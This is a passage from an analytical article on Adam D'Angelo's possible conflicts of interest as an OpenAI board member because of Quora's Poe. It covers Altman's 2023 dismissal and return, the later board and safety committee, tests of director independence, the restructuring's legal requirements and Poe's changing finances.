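Toner did not say exactly when the directors first seriously discussed dismissal, but her account suggests that it was before the GPTs announcement or very close to it. D'Angelo could have heard about GPTs before the public did, but it would be odd to assume so when the directors' main complaint was that Altman told them too little, and Toner testified that she was used to the board being poorly informed. It is more plausible that D'Angelo was still undecided on 6 November and that the announcement persuaded him to support dismissal. No public account appears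 to establish when he decided.

The board's choice of Murati to succeed Altman is hard to explain as an attempt to stop the GPT Store. In the statement that dismissed Altman, the directors described her as the leader of OpenAI's research, product and safety work. A board trying to slow a product would not normally promote the executive in charge of products. OpenAI opened the store in January 2024, while D'Angelo was still a director. That is weaker evidence, because Altman was back by then and D'Angelo may have been unable to prevent the opening.

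D'Angelo also had a reason to avoid seriously damaging OpenAI, because Poe resold its models and Quora could have lost some of its most popular bots. But Poe had other suppliers, and WilmerHale found that the directors had not expected the firing to destabilise OpenAI. Sutskever said he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. If D'Angelo expected an orderly change of chief executive, he would have seen little risk to Poe.

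The directors' brief discussion of a merger with Anthropic also counts somewhat against the theory. Sutskever testified that, during the weekend after the firing, they considered a proposal for Anthropic to take over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed it and recalled that none of the others did. The merger would have combined two of Poe's main suppliers and weakened Quora's bargaining position, so someone protecting Quora's interests should have disliked it. But it might also have led OpenAI to drop consumer products that competed with Poe. Sutskever remembered Toner as the most supportive and did not describe D'Angelo's view separately.

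### D'Angelo's part in bringing Altman back

During the crisis, The Information described D'Angelo as a central figure in the struggle and suggested that his stubbornness might be affecting the debate over reinstating Altman. One former Quora employee said that D'Angelo's trust was hard to earn and quickly lost, which fits the board's stated reason for firing Altman. Bloomberg's profile called him a key figure in the negotiations to bring Altman back.

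In texts shown at the trial, sent during those negotiations between the evening of 19 November and the next morning, Altman told Murati that D'Angelo was "trying to get the board to agree to a configuration". Altman did not describe the configuration, but said that he and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had told D'Angelo it would not work. The board instead chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. GeekWire reported that by 21 November Altman was proposing the new board on which D'Angelo would stay.

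D'Angelo's willingness to negotiate fits a commercial motive as well as an honest one. He was looking for a compromise while employees were still preparing their letter, which more than 750 of them eventually signed. Someone who had removed Altman to protect Poe might have been expected to resist his return to the end. But by then it was clear that the firing had put OpenAI at risk, and a settlement protected Quora's supplier and, as it turned out, D'Angelo's board seat.

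Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, drew a stronger conclusion from the result. He asked whether D'Angelo would have stayed on the board, with Altman's public backing, if D'Angelo had voted without a legitimate reason. D'Angelo probably would not have stayed if Altman had known of a plot to save Poe, but Altman also had his own reasons to make peace.

None of the other three directors who voted for removal had a reported stake in Poe. Their votes are good evidence that Poe does not explain the firing as a whole, because distrust of Altman was enough to persuade them. They are weaker evidence about D'Angelo, since people can vote the same way for different reasons. He could have distrusted Altman as much as Toner did and also expected the firing to benefit Poe. Because the other three were one vote short without him, that expectation would have decided the outcome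 if he would not have signed otherwise. His signature on the termination document does not show whether distrust alone would have been enough.

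## The seat D'Angelo kept and how OpenAI defines independence

Of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman, only D'Angelo stayed on the board after Altman's return. The settlement left three directors: D'Angelo, Taylor as chair, and Summers. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. Altman did not rejoin the board until March 2024.

D'Angelo probably kept his seat for practical reasons. Sutskever had changed sides and worked under Altman, and Toner had quarrelled openly with Altman over her paper, while D'Angelo was already negotiating with Altman and Microsoft. The deal also gave each side something it wanted. Altman got his job back, and Toner, his most determined opponent on the board, left. The old board got a review of the dismissal, two outsiders to oversee it, and one continuing director who knew the complaints first-hand. If Altman had told the board seven months earlier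 that D'Angelo should probably go, as Toner testified, then accepting D'Angelo was a real concession.

The settlement did not address Poe, and it made recusal harder. If D'Angelo withdrew from a decision, only Taylor and Summers remained. Taylor was by then building Sierra, a start-up whose chatbots use OpenAI's models, so decisions about how OpenAI sold those models affected his company as well as Quora. If both men had withdrawn, Summers would have decided alone. The board still had only these three members when OpenAI opened the GPT Store in January 2024.

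The board grew to seven directors in March. NTD's *Sam Altman returns to OpenAI's board of directors amid reshuffle* names the three people who joined alongside Altman: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, formerly head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, formerly of Sony; and Fidji Simo, chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. On a board of that size, D'Angelo could recuse himself from a discussion without much disruption.

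### The safety committee and the two boards

On 28 May 2024 the board created a Safety and Security Committee, with D'Angelo, Taylor, Seligman and Altman as members (OpenAI, 2024). At first the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, beginning with a 90-day review of OpenAI's safeguards. In September OpenAI rebuilt it without Altman, under Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. D'Angelo stayed on, and Fortune (2024) reported that the committee could now delay a launch until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. OpenAI's tax filing for 2024 describes the committee as "independent" and dates it from May, although Altman, the chief executive, was a member until September.

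The committee's power to delay launches matters for the conflict because a delay could help or hurt Quora. If OpenAI holds back a model, ChatGPT has nothing new to offer for a while and Poe can still sell the latest models from Anthropic and Google, but Poe also loses a product it would have resold. Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information. It is not public whether D'Angelo took part or how he voted. Kolter said that nobody had resisted the delays, which suggests that they were not controversial inside OpenAI.

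OpenAI's later announcements name Kolter as chair but do not list the other members, so the clear evidence that D'Angelo belonged to the committee dates from 2024. His place on the main board is better documented. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the charity became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints the Group's directors and can replace them at any time. Every Foundation director except Kolter also joined the Group's board, so D'Angelo now sits on both. A September 2026 list of the Foundation's directors includes him, and nothing suggests that he had left by early December.

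D'Angelo's second seat strengthens the antitrust argument against him because it makes him a director of the for-profit company itself, not only of the charity that controls it. If OpenAI's and Quora's competing sales are large enough, the ban on shared directors would more clearly apply to him.

### What "independent" means

*Our structure* still calls D'Angelo an independent director. In 2023, OpenAI defined independence as holding no equity in the company. That test excludes people who would profit from OpenAI's growth, but not directors whose companies buy from it or compete with it.

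Stock exchanges use wider tests for the companies they list. Under the New York Stock Exchange's rules, a director is not independent if he or she works for another company and, in any of the last three financial years, payments between the two companies exceeded the greater of $1 million or 2% of the other company's revenue. Nasdaq's limit is the greater of $200,000 or 5% of the receiving company's revenue.

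D'Angelo could pass one test and fail the other. If Quora had revenue of $100 million, he would fail the New York test once Quora paid OpenAI more than $2 million a year. At 2023 list prices, that would cover about 14,000 subscribers like the GPT-4 user described earlier. He would easily pass the Nasdaq test, which compares the payments with the recipient's revenue, because 5% of OpenAI's revenue is far more than Quora could spend. D'Angelo's public estimate of Quora's spending on inference is too vague to show whether he would pass the New York test.

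| Test | What disqualifies a director | D'Angelo as Quora's chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 usage | Equity in OpenAI | Independent |
| Narrow management test | A job at OpenAI | Independent |
| Nasdaq | Payments above 5% of the recipient's revenue | Almost certainly independent |
| New York Stock Exchange | Payments above 2% of Quora's revenue | Depends on Quora's bill |
| Any commercial tie | Business with OpenAI or in its market | Not independent |

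The exchanges' limits apply to payments and don't account for competition. If Poe had used only Claude and taken thousands of subscribers from ChatGPT, Quora would have paid OpenAI nothing and D'Angelo would have met both exchanges' limits. The rules are therefore a better check on conflicts from Quora's business dealings with OpenAI than on conflicts from Poe's competition with ChatGPT.

### A conflict policy nobody outside has seen

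OpenAI has a separate policy on conflicts of interest. In March 2024, when it announced the result of the WilmerHale review, it said it was strengthening that policy and adopting new governance guidelines, but did not explain what would change. By September 2026 it had still not disclosed the details, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign whose latest review was signed by staff at two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the policy covers competitors or who decides when a director has to leave the room.

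A stock-market listing would reveal more about payments. American securities rules require a company going public to describe transactions over $120,000 in which a director has a material interest. OpenAI submitted its registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission in June 2026, but confidentially, and Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported that it had not decided when to list. Early coverage focused on Altman rather than D'Angelo. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expected closer scrutiny of Altman's large portfolio of personal investments.

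### The OpenAI Files

By then, two watchdog groups had made directors' outside interests central to a wider case against OpenAI. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, and the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for stricter treatment of large technology firms, published *The OpenAI Files* on 18 June 2025. The report covers OpenAI's restructuring, Altman's integrity, safety and transparency, and conflicts of interest. It draws on more than 200 sources, including testimony from dozens of former employees. In The Verge's *The OpenAI Files will help you understand how Sam Altman's company works*, Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, described the report as an archival project that left readers to draw their own conclusions.

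That description is slightly understated. In the press release for the report, The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises* (2025), the group's director accused Altman of lying to board members and "self-dealing". Both publishers said they had received no support from OpenAI's competitors. OpenAI declined to comment to The Verge.

The publishers' general finding was that directors with significant potential conflicts of interest were overseeing the decision to restructure. This applies less strongly to D'Angelo than to a director with money in OpenAI's partners. The restructuring removed the cap on investors' profits, which did not directly benefit someone without equity. It affected Poe indirectly, by allowing OpenAI to raise more money and become a better-funded supplier and rival. *Our structure* reports that the board approved the terms unanimously, so D'Angelo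 did not vote against them, though he may have abstained.

Not For Private Gain counts six of the Foundation's ten directors in September 2026 as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. It includes D'Angelo because Poe is "a major OpenAI customer", but does not mention that Poe also competes with ChatGPT, the part of the conflict that Loeber and the governance specialists considered most serious. This omission may explain why D'Angelo looks fairly ordinary on the list, since several of his colleagues' companies buy from OpenAI too.

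### Taylor, Sierra and the directors who are customers

Taylor is the closest comparison to D'Angelo. Inside Philanthropy (2026) describes him as chairing the Foundation's board while running Sierra. Like D'Angelo, he leads a company that builds on OpenAI's models and depends on the terms OpenAI offers. Sierra sells access to chatbots, as Poe does, but its customers are businesses that want to automate customer service, so it does not compete with ChatGPT for individual subscribers.

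Taylor promised to recuse himself from future decisions where Sierra's interests and OpenAI's overlap, whereas the main public statement about D'Angelo's recusals came from Altman, after Altman's dismissal. No one has published a list of the subjects either man's recusals cover, so outsiders have to trust both equally. If anything, Taylor's position makes D'Angelo's harder to challenge from inside, because Taylor, as chair, would have to apply any strict rule against directors with AI start-ups to himself.

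OpenAI has since appointed more customers to its boards. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez, head of the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of the American financial company BNY, would join both boards. It praised their experience of using technology in finance. Not For Private Gain pointed out that both companies buy enough from OpenAI to be featured as customers on its website. Altman had defended D'Angelo partly because a customer's view was useful, and OpenAI now seems to apply that reasoning generally. But neither company sells a rival to ChatGPT, so these appointments are a precedent only for D'Angelo's role as a customer.

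The OpenAI Foundation described a more precise recusal in September, when Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former OpenAI employee, joined its board and safety committee. Christiano also advises a US government centre that evaluates AI models, and the Foundation stated that in that job he would withdraw from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This recusal protects the government, not OpenAI, but its scope is clear. OpenAI could publish a similar statement about Poe without revealing confidential business.

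### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its restructuring, because they supervise charities in those states. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, records the terms agreed with California, and Delaware issued a matching statement. Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions by OpenAI and judged whether the company had complied with each. It had opposed much of the restructuring, which it calls a major loss for the public, but it marked OpenAI compliant on several points and distinguished breaches from cases where information was missing.

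| Requirement | Not For Private Gain's verdict, September 2026 | Bearing on D'Angelo |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the Group's directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant | OpenAI counts him as independent |
| The Group has a conflict policy, and only independent directors sit on its audit, pay and nominating committees | Uncertain | Committee members are not public |
| On safety and security, the Group's directors consider only the mission | Potentially noncompliant | He may not weigh Poe's interests |
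| Directors on both boards take yearly training in their duties | Presumed compliant | Applies to him |
| By late October 2026, a second director sits only on the Foundation's board | To be determined | He could have been moved |

Whether the Group's board meets the requirement of an independent majority depends on how independence is defined. In September 2026 the board had nine members. Eight were independent if only a job at OpenAI disqualifies a director. If any commercial tie does, only Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general, were independent. Counting D'Angelo too would have made four, one short of a majority. Before Vélez and Vince joined, the board had seven members, so four made a majority. The same three passed the stricter test, and reclassifying any one of D'Angelo, Taylor or Adebayo Ogunlesi, an infrastructure investor, would have produced a majority.

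OpenAI has a good legal answer to this criticism, because the agreements let the Group's own board decide whether an outside interest compromises a director's independence. If the board has decided that Poe does not compromise D'Angelo's independence, it has probably met the requirement, even if critics disagree. That is presumably why Not For Private Gain wrote "potentially". The weakness of this arrangement is that directors with outside businesses judge one another. The campaign asked OpenAI to name the directors it considers independent and publish the standard it uses.

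The duty to consider only the mission is stricter, but it covers only some decisions. In deciding whether a model is safe to release, D'Angelo may not consider Poe's revenue or the shareholders' profits. The duty does not cover subscription prices or a marketplace for chatbots, where Quora's interests are most direct. It also does not specify whether directors with such an interest must recuse themselves.

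Christiano's appointment appears to meet the last requirement in the table. It came after Not For Private Gain had noted that no second director was in place. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) dates it to 9 September. He attends the Group's board only as a non-voting observer. *Our structure* had said that an existing Foundation director would move into this role. Moving D'Angelo would have kept his experience for the Foundation while removing his vote on the business that competes with Poe. OpenAI appointed a newcomer instead, and D'Angelo kept both seats.

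### Poe after the subsidy

Quora's side of the conflict has also changed. In 2026 D'Angelo announced layoffs on the company's blog, without saying how many. Laffaz's *Quora Cuts Staff Across Teams* quotes his explanation that Poe "had been funding its growth with support from Quora" and now had to fund its own growth. The question-and-answer site was profitable and had covered Poe's losses. A smaller team would continue to run Poe, and the cuts also included staff who supported both products.

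A smaller Poe is less of a threat to ChatGPT, and D'Angelo's wealth may depend less on Poe than investors expected when they put in $75 million to expand it. Both points weaken the competitive conflict, although Poe and OpenAI still compete for the same users, and Laffaz lists ChatGPT among the products putting pressure on Poe. The transactional conflict may have become sharper. Quora could absorb a rise in OpenAI's prices while it subsidised Poe. If Poe has to support itself, it must respond to a rise by raising its own prices, limiting its users' messages or cutting more staff. Each change in what OpenAI charges therefore matters more to Poe than it did in 2023, even if the sums are smaller.

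In November 2026 D'Angelo stepped down as Quora's chief executive and became executive chair of its board. John Peacock succeeded him as chief executive. This answers part of the case for D'Angelo's resignation from OpenAI's board, because he no longer runs a competitor day to day. Semafor had defended Hoffman's seat partly by arguing that he did not manage Inflection, and D'Angelo can now make a similar argument about Quora.

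D'Angelo is still closer to Quora than Hoffman was to Inflection. An executive chair usually works for the company and leads the board, which appoints and supervises the chief executive. In that role D'Angelo owes Quora loyalty and can influence Poe's prices, budget and choice of suppliers. He also co-founded Quora and put $20 million of his own money into it in 2012, and his new title does not reduce any stake he still holds. If he learns at OpenAI that a price cut or a competing feature is coming, he has to keep it from Peacock, whose work he oversees.

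The formal tests apply to D'Angelo's new job much as they did to his old one. The New York Stock Exchange's rule covers any current employee of the other company, so it would stop applying to him only if he gave up his executive role. The antitrust ban on shared directors would apply even then, because it covers directors as well as officers.
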